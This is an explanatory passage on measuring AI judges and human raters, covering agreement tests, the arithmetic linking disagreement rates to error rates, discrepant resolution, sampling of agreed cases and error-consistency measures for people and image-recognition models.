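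Dorm and Vesterbacka describe their result as alignment with a noisy panel, not superiority to it. Before the experts began, the researchers had decided to call a judge adequate only if the experts agreed enough with one another. The researchers required a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.80 on whether an answer stated a fact. The experts reached 0.53, so the researchers didn't declare the judge adequate.

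### Can an AI replace a human rater?

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives a formal rule for comparing an AI with human raters. The test sets aside one human rater at a time, then compares both that person's answers and the AI's with the remaining raters' answers.

Suppose that, out of 100 items, the AI and the excluded person match the others equally well on 80, the person matches them better on 12, and the AI matches them better on eight. If ties count for both, the person does at least as well as the AI on 92% of items, and the AI does at least as well as the person on 88%. Because an AI is cheaper, the test lets it fall short by a margin, ε. The recommended margin for expert raters is 0.2, which lets the AI be up to 20 percentage points behind. Here it is only four points behind, and a paired t-test shows that a true shortfall of 20 points is very unlikely.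 The AI therefore "wins" against this person, even though the person was the better match on more items.

The researchers repeat this for every rater and correct for running several tests. If the AI wins against at least half of the raters, it can replace them under the rule.

Redpine's judge won against all three experts. Dorm and Vesterbacka don't treat this as proof that the judge is good enough, because the test becomes easier when the raters disagree more. If all the raters tossed coins, an AI that also tossed coins would match them as well as they matched each other. With enough items it would pass, though its answers would be worthless. A fixed minimum like the one in the ETS guidelines would prevent this.

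*AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the idea to projects in which different people rate different items. It compares agreement within a panel of people and an AI to agreement within an all-human panel. About 100 items are often enough. The paper recommends always reporting the level of human agreement alongside the result, since passing means little when that level is very low. It also warns that the test can't detect errors that the AI shares with the human raters. The original test has the same limitation, because both tests use people's answers as the standard.

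### When experts have reasons to differ

Human experts can agree very little with each other, even in a field where mistakes are dangerous. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental-health problems. They trained together for 90 minutes, then scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy and the severity of potential harm. The pooled intraclass correlation was 0.269, which means that only about 27% of the variation in scores reflected differences between the responses. On individual qualities, the correlation ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. The psychiatrists disagreed most on responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least on those about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

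The researchers found a pattern that random error would not produce. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2 for how clearly they set out the limits of what a chatbot can do. A colleague gave 170 responses a 4 on this quality, and the first psychiatrist gave 163 of them a 2. In interviews, the psychiatrists described different priorities. One looked first for anything that could hurt the user, another for encouragement to seek help, and the third for sensitivity to the user's culture. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such scores produces a compromise that may not match any expert's view. An AI judge that copied one of these psychiatrists exactly could look excellent or poor, depending on which of the others a researcher compared it with.

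The low correlation probably exaggerates how far apart the psychiatrists were. Intraclass correlation falls when cases resemble each other, and many of the responses received similar scores. For most kinds of risk, the average deviation was around half a point on the five-point scale. Three interviews are weak evidence about how psychiatrists in general think, but these three differed consistently, so more training on the same scale might not have removed their disagreement.

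Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GrowLoop*, allow for such differences when they evaluate an AI judge. They study how human a chatbot's replies sound, and they think two listeners can disagree about this without either being wrong. For example, one person may find a short reply cold while another sees it as respectful restraint. Their panel was unanimous on only about half of the replies. The AI judge has to give the same answer as the panel when the panel agrees, but when the panel is split, its answer only has to be one that a reasonable person might give.

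The approach depends on sorting the cases correctly, which is difficult with a small panel. If 70% of people would prefer one answer and 30% another, three randomly chosen raters will still be unanimous 37% of the time. An AI that sided with the minority would then be marked wrong on a matter of taste. The opposite mistake, excusing a real error as a matter of taste, is more serious in a field like mental health. Experts may be split because the question has no single answer, or because it has one and some of them have missed it. The psychiatrists disagreed more about suicide than about most other subjects, so a rule that excused the AI wherever experts differ would be most lenient in some of the cases where a bad response could be fatal.

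## What can a disagreement rate tell us about accuracy?

When a question has a single right answer, the disagreement rate puts loose limits on how often the person and the AI can be wrong, even if nobody knows what that answer is. Checking the disputed cases against a reference standard shows which side makes fewer errors. Finding out how many errors each side makes also requires checking some of the cases where they agree.

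### Limits that follow from the count

Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 of 1,000 cases. At least one of them is wrong on each of those 100, so together they make at least 100 errors. In general, their error rates add up to at least the disagreement rate, so at least one of them must have an error rate of at least half the disagreement rate. Here the disagreement rate is 10%, so at least one of the two is wrong on 5% or more of the cases.

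D also limits how far apart the two error rates can be. When both sides give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so agreed cases add equally to each side's error total. Any difference between the totals must come from the 100 disputed cases, so the error rates differ by at most D. If a hospital knew that its radiologist was wrong on 4% of such cases, the AI's error rate would have to be between 6% and 14%.

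When there are only two possible answers, an exact equation links these quantities:

D = human error + AI error − 2 × joint error

The person's error rate and the AI's error rate both include the joint errors, the cases where both are wrong. Adding the two rates therefore counts every joint error twice. With only two possible answers, the person and the AI always agree when both are wrong, so the disagreement rate D is the sum of their error rates minus twice the joint error rate. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell derive the same equation for the agreement rate, 1 − D, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*.

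The FDA guidance includes an invented example that readers can use to check the equation. It covers 220 people, and the right answer is known for each. A new test is wrong about 8 people and an existing test is wrong about 15. These counts include 7 people whom both tests get wrong. The tests should therefore disagree on 8 + 15 − (2 × 7) = 9 people, which matches the number of disagreements in the example.

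With three or more possible answers, a joint error can also be a disagreement, as in the example of the mole and the melanoma, so the equation needs an extra term:

D = human error + AI error − 2 × joint error + share of cases with two different wrong answers

*How many classifiers do we need?* (2024) includes a similar term in its analysis of groups of AI classifiers.

The joint error is what makes D hard to interpret. The two teams below answer yes-or-no questions and have the same disagreement rate.

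| | Strong team | Weak team |
|---|---|---|
| Person's error rate | 5% | 30% |
| AI's error rate | 5% | 30% |
| Joint error | 0% | 25% |
| Disagreement rate | 5 + 5 − 0 = 10% | 30 + 30 − 50 = 10% |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 0% | 28% |
| Team error rate if arbitration gets every dispute right | 0% | 25% |

Every answer the strong team agrees on is right, so a good arbitrator could remove all of its errors. More than a quarter of the weak team's agreed answers are wrong, and nobody sends those cases to arbitration. The error rates could be far higher, because D stays the same if both members reverse every answer. A disagreement rate of 10% is compatible with any average error rate from 5% to 95%.

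If we treat the person as always right, the AI's apparent error rate is 10% in both teams, which is double the true rate in the strong team and a third of it in the weak one. Hui and Walter (1980) mention this kind of overestimate in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, noting that a computer's errors look inflated when researchers take a physician's diagnosis as correct. The FDA similarly notes that a new test may disagree with an existing one because it is worse or because it is better, and that no statistical method can determine which from the disagreements alone.

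Some AI researchers nevertheless use disagreement to estimate error. In *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement*, Jiang and Baek (2022) trained the same neural network twice from different random starting points. The two versions could have disagreed on anything from none of the cases to twice their error rate, but their disagreement rate was remarkably close to their error rate. By the equation for two answers, that happens when the versions share half their errors. There is no particular reason to expect a person and an AI to do the same. The strong team shares none of its errors and the weak team shares five-sixths, so this rule would wrongly estimate a 10% error rate for both.

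Madani, Pennock and Flake claim less for the method in *Co-Validation*. They show that when the same procedure trains two models independently, and the models disagree at rate D, their average error rate is at least (1 − √(1 − 2D)) / 2. For D = 10%, that is 5.3%, barely above the general minimum of 5%. They also warn that the true error rate can be much higher if the models often make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, a procedure that always produces a model with one fixed answer shows no disagreement, however bad the answer is.

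### Alarms that need no right answers

A minimum on the error rates is still useful for catching failures. Suppose a hospital requires its radiologist and its AI each to be wrong on no more than 4% of cases. If they disagree on 10%, their error rates add up to at least 10%, which is more than the 8% allowed, so the hospital knows without checking any cases that at least one of them fails the requirement. But if the hospital allows each of them 5%, a disagreement rate of 10% doesn't show that either the strong team or the weak one fails the requirement.

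Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, develops this reasoning into what he calls a logic of unsupervised evaluation. It starts from an asymmetry. If two experts disagree on a test, they can't both have perfect scores. If they agree on everything, no score is ruled out, because both could be entirely right or entirely wrong. (Full agreement does show that their scores are equal, since their answers are identical.)

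The method considers every possible make-up of the unknown answer key, such as 12 "yes" and 8 "no" answers on a test of 20 questions. For each one, it works out which scores the experts could have achieved, given their answers. If no answer key would let all of them meet a required standard, at least one has failed it, and the alarm goes off.

Corrada-Emmanuel demonstrates the method on 25 pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench, a benchmark on which graders decide whether answer A or B is better or the two are tied. The graders were the language model GPT-4 and the benchmark's authors. One grader chose A 5 times, B 10 times and a tie 10 times. The other chose A 4 times, B 18 times and a tie 3 times.

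Suppose each grader has to recognise more than two-thirds of the pairs in which A is better, and likewise for B and for ties. A grader who chose A only 4 times can meet this standard only if A is better in at most 5 pairs. Likewise, a grader who chose 3 ties can meet it only if there are at most 4 real ties, and a grader who chose B 10 times can meet it only if B is better in at most 14 pairs. These limits add up to 23 pairs, but there are 25, so at least one grader must fall short, whatever the right answers are.

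Corrada-Emmanuel reports that the alarm would go off for any standard above 46%, but these totals don't support a figure that low. If A were better in 6 pairs and B in 15, with 4 ties, both graders could have got at least two-thirds right in every category.

This version of the alarm uses only each grader's totals, so two graders with the same totals could disagree about every pair without setting it off. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) explains that a version comparing their answers pair by pair could catch this. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (2024) applies the idea to two-answer tasks, with three commercial language models grading another model's arithmetic.

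Corrada-Emmanuel compares the method to a smoke alarm, and like one, it doesn't reveal the cause of the problem. Either grader may be wrong, or the question may have no right answer, as with some of the chatbot replies that divided the psychiatrists. He suggests that researchers who build an answer key from disagreeing experts should report how accurate those experts could be at best. MT-Bench's human experts agree about 80% of the time. If two experts disagree on 20% of cases and each case has a right answer, at least one of the experts is wrong on 10% or more of all the cases.

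### Estimates that depend on assumptions

Statisticians can turn these limits into estimates by adding assumptions. For a person and an AI with two possible answers, the equation has one known quantity, D, and three unknowns: the two error rates and the joint error. A common assumption is that errors are independent, meaning that when one side is wrong on a case, the other is no more or less likely to be wrong on it. The joint error is then the product of the two error rates, but one equation is still too few to solve for the two remaining unknowns.

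Adding a third judge solves the problem, as Platanios and colleagues show. Three judges form three pairs, which gives three equations for three error rates. With independent errors, D = e₁ + e₂ − 2e₁e₂ for judges 1 and 2, where e₁ and e₂ are their error rates. This rearranges to 1 − 2D = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂). Combining the equations for all three pairs gives the first judge's error rate:

1 − 2e₁ = √[(1 − 2D₁₂)(1 − 2D₁₃) / (1 − 2D₂₃)]

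Here D₁₂ is the disagreement rate between judges 1 and 2, and so on. The formula also requires each judge to be right more than half the time, since reversing every judge's answers would leave the disagreement rates unchanged.

Suppose a radiologist and an AI are each wrong on 20% of cases, and a second radiologist is wrong on 10%. If all their errors are independent, the first radiologist and the AI disagree on 32% of cases, and each disagrees with the second radiologist on 26%. The formula recovers all three error rates exactly from these disagreement rates. But if the first radiologist and the AI are both wrong on the same 18% of cases, they disagree on only 4%, while their disagreement with the second radiologist stays at 26%.

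| | First radiologist | AI | Second radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Estimate when all errors are independent | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Estimate when the first radiologist and the AI share most errors | 2% | 2% | 25% |

The formula treats shared errors as shared accuracy, so the best of the three judges appears to be by far the worst. The wrong estimates fit the disagreement rates perfectly, so the rates alone can't reveal the mistake. This could realistically happen with an AI that learned from radiologists' past verdicts. Human experts' errors can also fail to be independent. In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026), 44 of 45 pairs of experts disagreed less often than independent errors would predict.

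Adding more judges doesn't remove the need for an assumption. If errors can overlap in any way, there are always more unknowns than equations, and the difference equals the number of judges. Platanios and colleagues therefore choose the solution in which errors are closest to independent, among those that fit. On two real data sets, their estimates came within a few percentage points of the true error rates. In the example above, however, a fully independent solution fits exactly, so their method would select it and be wrong in the same way.

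Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, introduced a widely used model for questions with any number of possible answers. They had in mind patient records in which several observers might record the same fact differently. The model gives each observer a separate rate for every kind of mistake, such as calling a mild case severe. The calculation starts with provisional answers, perhaps from a majority vote, and uses them to estimate each observer's error rates. It then revises the answers, giving more weight to observers who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

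The usual form of this model assumes that, among cases with the same right answer, one observer's mistakes are unrelated to another's. It also treats whatever hidden category best explains the pattern of answers as the truth. Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, point out that the answers can't confirm that this category is the truth. If several readers respond to whether a shadow looks suspicious, the model may estimate how well each recognises a suspicious-looking shadow rather than how well each recognises cancer. They prove that when all the judges depend on the same imperfect representation of a case, adding judges can't push the error rate below a fixed minimum. Nor can any statistic calculated from the judges' answers distinguish a correct consensus from a mistaken one.

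Hui and Walter's method requires only two judges, provided that both examine the same two groups of people and the condition is more common in one group than in the other. In each group, the pair can give four combinations of results (both positive, both negative, or one of each in either order). The four shares add up to 100%, so each group supplies three independent numbers, or six in all. There are also six unknowns: each judge's false-positive and false-negative rates, and the share of people with the condition in each group. The method assumes that the judges' errors are independent among people with the condition and among people without it, and that each judge has the same error rates in both groups.

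They tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, using results from 555 people in a US school district and 1,322 at a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that the Mantoux missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine 3.1%. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, the Mantoux had missed 3.0% and the Tine 3.3%. These rates are close to the estimates, but the patients came from the same sanatorium study, and the comparison does not cover false positives.

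Both assumptions would be doubtful if a hospital group applied the method to a radiologist and an AI at two sites. Hui and Walter consider independence reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. But a radiologist and an AI reading the same scan can both miss a tumour that barely shows. Their error rates might also differ between the sites, for instance if one site treats more patients with early disease, which is harder to see. Because the model has as many unknowns as data, a good fit would not be evidence that the assumptions hold.

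Some statistical models allow errors to be related, but researchers have to choose the form of that relationship. The FDA warns that different models can fit the same data equally well and still give very different estimates of accuracy. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019), a review of methods for use without a perfect reference standard, describes studies that found the same problem. The FDA advises researchers using these models to report results under a range of assumptions. Tests of fit are not a dependable safeguard, because they have trouble detecting violations of the independence assumption, as *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research* (van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues) found.

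### Checking only the disputed cases

Suppose the hospital now checks all 100 disputed cases against a reference standard and finds that the radiologist was wrong on 60 and the AI on 40. Nobody has checked the 900 agreed cases, which contain an unknown number of joint errors, J. The radiologist has therefore made 60 + J errors and the AI 40 + J. Whatever J is, the radiologist made 20 more errors than the AI, so the radiologist's error rate is 2 percentage points higher.

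The error rates themselves remain almost unknown, because J could be anything from 0 to 900. The radiologist's error rate could be anywhere from 6% to 96%, and the AI's from 4% to 94%.

McNemar's test can show whether one side makes more errors than the other, as well as whether it flags more cases. The calculation now uses the 60 disputes that the radiologist got wrong and the 40 that the AI got wrong, which gives (|60 − 40| − 1)² / 100 = 3.61, just under the usual threshold of 3.84. The AI made fewer errors on these 1,000 cases, but the evidence that it would do so on similar cases in future is borderline. An approximate 95% interval for the underlying difference in error rates runs from 0 to 4 percentage points. The number of cases that both got wrong does not affect the test result.

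FDA says that checking disputes against a reference standard can show which of two tests is right more often, but not how much more often. This is compatible with the hospital knowing that the gap is exactly 2 points, because FDA is concerned with the relative size of the difference, with sensitivity and specificity, and with how the result carries over to other groups of people.

How many more errors one reader makes than another, in relative terms, depends on how many errors they share. With no joint errors, the hospital's radiologist makes 60 errors to the AI's 40, which is 50% more. With 250 joint errors, the totals are 310 and 290, and the radiologist makes only 7% more. In FDA's example of 220 people, the existing test made eight times as many errors as the new test in the nine disputes (eight to one), but fewer than twice as many overall (15 to 8).

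A difference in sensitivity also depends on the agreed cases. In the nine disputes, the new test found five people with the condition whom the existing test missed, and it missed one whom the existing test found, so it detected four more people. Calculating the difference in sensitivity means dividing those four by the total number of people with the condition. That total was 51, including six who were not among the disputes because both tests missed them.

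Researchers can go wrong if they fill this gap by assuming that the tests are right whenever they agree. In a practice called discrepant resolution, they check only the disputed results, correct the existing test's results where it was wrong, and calculate the new test's accuracy from the revised results. In FDA's example, this makes the new test's sensitivity appear to be 97.8% (45 out of 46), when it is 86.3% (44 out of 51). Six ill people whom both tests missed still count as healthy, and one healthy person whom both tests flagged still counts as ill.

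The revision also raises the apparent agreement rate from 95.9% to 99.5%. The rate cannot fall, because the revision can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. FDA observes that even settling each dispute by coin toss would raise the rate. Here, coin tosses would settle about half of the nine disputes in the new test's favour, raising agreement to about 98%.

*Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) shows that discrepant resolution always raises a test's estimated sensitivity and specificity, but either the revised or the uncorrected estimates can be closer to the truth. In a hypothetical example, a test with a true sensitivity of 98% appears to have a sensitivity of only 67.1% because the existing test makes errors. Researchers can't tell which estimates are closer without information about the agreed cases.

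All of this assumes that the check is a true reference standard. FDA says that if it is only another fallible test, it reveals little or nothing about the new test's performance. The same caution applies when a third reader settles the disputes, because that reader may also be wrong.

### Checking everything that either side flagged

Some screening programmes follow up every case that either the person or the AI flagged, so they learn the answers for the cases both flagged as well as the disputed ones. Only the cases that both cleared remain unchecked. Chang and Zhang study a similar situation, in which AI agents search a collection and a human assessor judges only the items that at least one agent selected.

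They show that the overlap between the agents' finds can reveal a minimum number of misses. For a person and an AI, the number of real cases that both missed is at least:

(found only by the person × found only by the AI) / found by both

This holds if each side is at least as likely to find a case the other found as one the other missed. A small overlap then implies many misses. In Chang and Zhang's invented example, three AI reviewers select 200 of 1,000 papers, and human experts accept 120 of them. From those judgements alone, the reviewers could have found anywhere from 13% to 100% of the acceptable papers. The overlap between the reviewers' choices implies that they missed at least 150 acceptable papers, so they found at most 44%.

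The minimum can be much too low when both sides tend to miss the same cases. In the FDA's example, both tests found 39 people with the condition, the new test alone found five, and the existing test alone found one. The formula gives 5 × 1 / 39, or about 0.13 people missed by both, but the two tests had missed the same six people. A large overlap can therefore mean that both sides find the easy cases and miss the hard ones.

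### Checking a sample of the agreed cases

To estimate the error rates themselves, the hospital needs to check some of its agreed cases too. Suppose it picks 150 of the 900 at random and finds that both sides were wrong on 3. That 2% rate implies about 18 joint errors in all 900. The radiologist's total is then about 78 errors (7.8%) and the AI's about 58 (5.8%). Even if arbitration settled every dispute correctly, the team error rate would be about 1.8%.

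With only 3 errors in the sample, these estimates are rough. The 95% score interval for 3 out of 150 runs from 0.7% to 5.7%, or from about 6 to 51 joint errors among the 900 agreed cases. The radiologist's error rate on the 1,000 cases could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 6.6% to 11.1%, and the AI's from 4.6% to 9.1%. These ranges overlap, but the two rates can't be equal on these cases, because joint errors raise both of them by the same amount and the 2-point difference remains. (The ranges are slightly too wide, because the usual formula doesn't allow for the fact that the hospital checked a sixth of all the agreed cases.)

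The hospital also has to weight the results. Of the 250 cases it has now checked, the radiologist was wrong on 63 and the AI on 43. Dividing by 250 would give error rates of 25% and 17%, about three times too high, because disputes make up 40% of the checked cases but only 10% of all cases. The hospital has to count each agreed case in the sample six times, since it represents six in the full set.

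The FDA accepts a design in which researchers apply the reference standard to every disagreement and to a random sample of agreements. If staff instead chose agreed cases that looked doubtful, those cases would probably have a higher error rate than the rest, and the estimated error rate among agreements would be too high.

The sample size depends on how precise the estimate has to be. If p is the expected share of agreed answers that are wrong and m is the acceptable margin of error, then the number of checks for 95% confidence is approximately:

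n = 3.84 × p(1 − p) / m²

For p = 2% and a margin of 1 percentage point, the formula gives a sample size of about 750. A smaller sample is enough when the whole collection is small, because the sample then covers much of it. The table shows approximate sample sizes for p = 2%, adjusted for the size of the collection.

| Margin of error | 900 agreed cases | 90,000 agreed cases |
|---|---|---|
| ±2 percentage points | 160 | 190 |
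| ±1 percentage point | 410 | 750 |
| ±0.5 percentage points | 690 | 2,900 |

In a large collection, halving the margin of error takes about four times as many checks. But for a margin of 1 percentage point, a collection 100 times larger needs less than twice as many checks.

The formula requires a guess at p, which could come from a small pilot sample. Chang and Zhang show how many extra checks a cautious method can require. In their example, they want to estimate how many acceptable papers are among the 800 that the AI reviewers did not select, to within 5% of the full collection of 1,000. A simple bound that works for any p requires 473 checks, while an exact calculation for a sample from a collection of that size requires only 192.

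If the aim is only to show that joint errors are rare, the hospital can choose a sample size on the assumption that it will find none. When a sample of n cases contains no errors, the true share of errors is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. To support a claim that fewer than 1% of agreed answers are wrong, the hospital would need to check about 300 and find no errors.

Sampling separately from cases that both sides flagged and cases that both cleared can make checking more efficient. Hawkins and colleagues give an invented example in which a new test and an existing one each examine 3,000 specimens. They take 200 specimens from each of the four combinations of results and apply a perfect check to all 800. The new test's sensitivity appeared to be 90% when measured against the existing test, but the perfect check puts it at 95.6%, plus or minus 1.4 points. They calculate that reaching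 the same precision would take about 1,450 checks if specimens were chosen without regard to the earlier results.

A sample of checked cases also makes statistical models more reliable. According to an NIH summary, Paul Albert and Lori Dodd found it nearly impossible to tell competing models apart without a reference standard. With reference results for even a small percentage of cases, their estimates no longer depended much on how they assumed the tests' errors were related. An imperfect check is less helpful, and Umemneku Chikere and colleagues say more research is needed on whether applying one to some of the cases where the tests agree removes enough of the bias.

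Sampling is hardest when the condition is rare. If 2 in every 1,000 of the Aberdeen women whom both the readers and Mia cleared had cancer, a random sample of 150 would probably include no cancers. Finding about ten would mean checking 5,000 women. Doctors can't perform biopsies on thousands of women whose scans look normal, so the programme has to rely on its three-year follow-up.

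## How often do people and AI make the same mistakes?

A person and an AI can correct each other only where they make different mistakes. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, the people were wrong on about 31% of cases, the AI on about 23%, and both on about 10%. A tie-breaker who picked the right answer in every dispute would cut the team's error rate to about 10%, the lowest rate possible when choosing between the two answers.

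The team error rate therefore can't be lower than the joint error rate. The joint error rate can't be higher than the lower of the person's and the AI's error rates, since a case counts only if both get it wrong. On yes-or-no questions, both give the same wrong answer in every joint error, so no disagreement draws attention to the case. With more options, they sometimes give different wrong answers, as in the example of the mole and the melanoma, so a tie-breaker at least looks at the case.

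### Error consistency

Two accurate judges are both right on most cases, so they usually succeed or fail together even if their mistakes are unrelated. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed error consistency to measure how far the overlap exceeds that level. It applies Cohen's kappa to whether each judge was right or wrong:

error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

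"Observed" is the share of cases on which both judges are right or both are wrong. "Expected" is the share that independent errors would produce, p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the judges' accuracies. A score of 1 means the judges fail on exactly the same cases, and 0 means their errors overlap no more than they would by chance. Calculating the score requires knowing the right answers, so a hospital can't get it from its disagreement rate alone.

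Suppose two judges are each right on 90% of 1,000 yes-or-no cases. If their errors are independent, both are right on 810 cases and both are wrong on 10, so they agree on 820 cases and 1.2% of those agreed answers are wrong. If error consistency is 0.5 instead, they agree on 910 cases, halfway between the 820 expected from independent errors and all 1,000. One judge is wrong in each of the 90 disagreements. The other 110 of their 200 errors come from 55 cases that both got wrong, so 6% of their agreed answers are wrong.

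| Error consistency | Disagreement rate | Joint error (floor on team error) | Agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.11 (no shared errors) | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 0 (independent errors) | 18% | 1% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 5.5% | 6.0% |
| 1 (identical errors) | 0% | 10% | 10% |

When the accuracies stay the same, less disagreement means more joint errors. Moving from independent errors to a score of 0.5 halves the disagreement rate but raises the floor on the team's error rate from 1% to 5.5%. A manager who saw only the disagreement rate could mistake the change for an improvement.

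*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for two equally accurate judges, the score can be read as the share of cases on which the second judge would have to copy the first's success or failure, if it was independent on the rest. A score of 0.5, for example, would result from copying on half the cases.

Real judges can reach such scores without copying, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 cases are easy, with each judge wrong on 2.5% of them, and 200 are hard, with each wrong on 40%. Each judge still makes 100 errors in total. Even if their errors are unrelated within each group, both judges are wrong on about 33 cases, compared with 10 if all cases were equally hard. Error consistency is then 0.25. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) shows algebraically that the score measures how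 closely the cases an AI gets wrong match the cases people find hard. The score therefore depends on the mix of easy and hard cases, and may not carry over from one set of cases to another.

### When a low score is not reassuring

Geirhos and colleagues intended error consistency to be independent of accuracy, but Klein and colleagues show that it still partly depends on it. If both judges are always right, the formula divides by zero and gives no score. If only one is always right, the score is 0 whatever the other does. In general, the maximum possible score falls as the difference between their accuracies grows.

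This cap matters for teams in which the AI is much more accurate than the person. Suppose the person is right on 90% of cases and the AI on 99%, and the person is wrong on every case the AI gets wrong. Their errors overlap as much as they can at those accuracies, and the person can't correct any of the AI's mistakes, yet error consistency is only 0.17. A better measure of whether a person is a useful check on an AI is the share of the AI's errors that the person gets right, which is zero here.

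The score is also imprecise in small studies. When Klein and colleagues simulated judges with a true score of 0.5, the 95% interval was about 0.2 wide with 400 cases, and wider when accuracy was close to 0 or 100%. They recommend testing each judge on at least 1,000 cases, ideally a set on which its accuracy is about 75%.

### Which wrong answer, and how confidently

Error consistency records only whether each judge was right, so two judges who are always wrong get a perfect score of 1 even if they never give the same answer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) points out this problem and introduces Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), a measure that counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes confidence into account.

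CAPA uses the probability each side gives to every option. Suppose a person thinks a skin lesion is 70% likely to be a mole, 20% melanoma and 10% carcinoma, while an AI puts the chances at 60%, 10% and 30%. If each drew an answer at random from these probabilities, they would match with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.47. The observed agreement is the average of this figure over all cases. Two models split 51–49 and 49–51 on a yes-or-no question would match about 50% of the time, whereas comparing only their top answers would count the case as a complete disagreement.

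The expected agreement comes from two imaginary judges who give the right answer the same average probabilities, a₁ and a₂, as the real ones do, and spread the rest evenly over the wrong options. If every question has k options, it is:

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

CAPA has the same form as kappa. People usually give only an answer, so researchers can assign it a probability of 1. If there are also only two options, CAPA equals error consistency.

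Error consistency and CAPA differ when questions have more than two options. Suppose the two judges with 90% accuracy and 55 joint errors had answered four-option questions. Their error consistency would be 0.5 whichever wrong answers they chose, but their CAPA would be 0.52 if they always chose the same wrong answer and 0.22 if they never did. In the second case, all 55 joint errors would be disputes, so a reviewer would see them.

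### People and image-recognition systems

Most direct comparisons of human and machine errors come from image recognition. Geirhos and colleagues used data from people who saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose one of 16 categories, such as "dog" or "chair". They compared these people's answers with those of 16 convolutional networks, then the standard kind of image-recognition system. On line drawings, and on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, error consistency between people and networks was close to zero. The networks shared mistakes with one another even more consistently than people did.

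Later systems come closer. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) reports that, averaged over 17 such experiments, pairs of people score 0.43, while three leading models score between 0.26 and 0.31 when paired with people. Klein and colleagues reanalyzed 52 models on the same benchmark and found that the gap between people and machines was statistically reliable, but most differences between models were not.

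Part of that gap may come from showing people each image for only a fifth of a second, in which they lose much of the fine detail, while the AI receives every pixel. When Wolff and colleagues blurred the images before giving them to one model, its score with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37. They chose the amount of blur that worked best on these same images, so the gain may be smaller on others. Radiologists have much longer to study a scan, which is one reason not to apply these numbers directly to hospitals.

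Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, showed people each image for 2.5 seconds. They distorted the images in six unusual ways, such as rebuilding a picture from small tiles of other pictures, because models trained on billions of web images have already seen ordinary blur and noise. The models' error consistency with people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45 according to a chart caption, though the main text gives 0 to 0.4. Li and colleagues conclude that people and machines still use different strategies. However, only one person saw each image, so the study has no error consistency score between people. If two people would have scored 0.45 on these images, then the most human-like models' mistakes would be as similar to a person's as another person's are.

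Athreya and Malladi tested 45 models on 80 black silhouettes of objects and compared them with ten people from an earlier study. Agreement between pairs of people averaged 0.49 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.81. Four commercial models, led by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, matched or exceeded that average in their agreement with people. The highest model scores, 0.54 to 0.59, were within the range for individual people compared with the rest of the group. With only 80 images, the evidence supports the conclusion that the best models agree with people about as much as people agree with each other, but not that they agree more.

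The overlap also changes with the difficulty of the images. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, sorted 65 kinds and levels of distortion by how much they reduced people's accuracy. When the distortion was mild, people's errors overlapped more with one another's than with the models'. When it was so severe that people were guessing, the overlap between people collapsed too, because random guesses have no shared pattern. Under mild distortion, several models came close to people on a stricter measure, which is how often two sides choose the same wrong category when both are wrong. In a team of a person and an AI, those shared mistakes would look like agreement.

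### Do more accurate models make more human mistakes?

More accurate models do not necessarily make more human-like mistakes. In Athreya and Malladi's study, 34 of the 45 models recognised more silhouettes than the average person did, but 30 of those 34 shared fewer mistakes with people than people shared with each other. The typical error consistency score in that group was about 78% of the human average. The models' rankings by accuracy and by error consistency were only loosely similar, with a rank correlation of 0.38.

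The cap on error consistency limits how independently the two properties can vary, although Athreya and Malladi treat them as free to do so. The ten people averaged 72% accuracy on the silhouettes. A model with 95% accuracy could score no higher than 0.24 with them, even if it failed only on silhouettes that everyone got wrong. Wolff and colleagues describe the same trade-off on their benchmark, where a model's score would approach 0 as its accuracy approached 100%. They also find that a family of models tends to score highest when its accuracy matches people's. The LAION-C results are harder to explain this way. The average person was right on 47% of images and the best model on 67.5%. Those overall accuracies would allow a score of about 0.6, well above the 0.45 observed.

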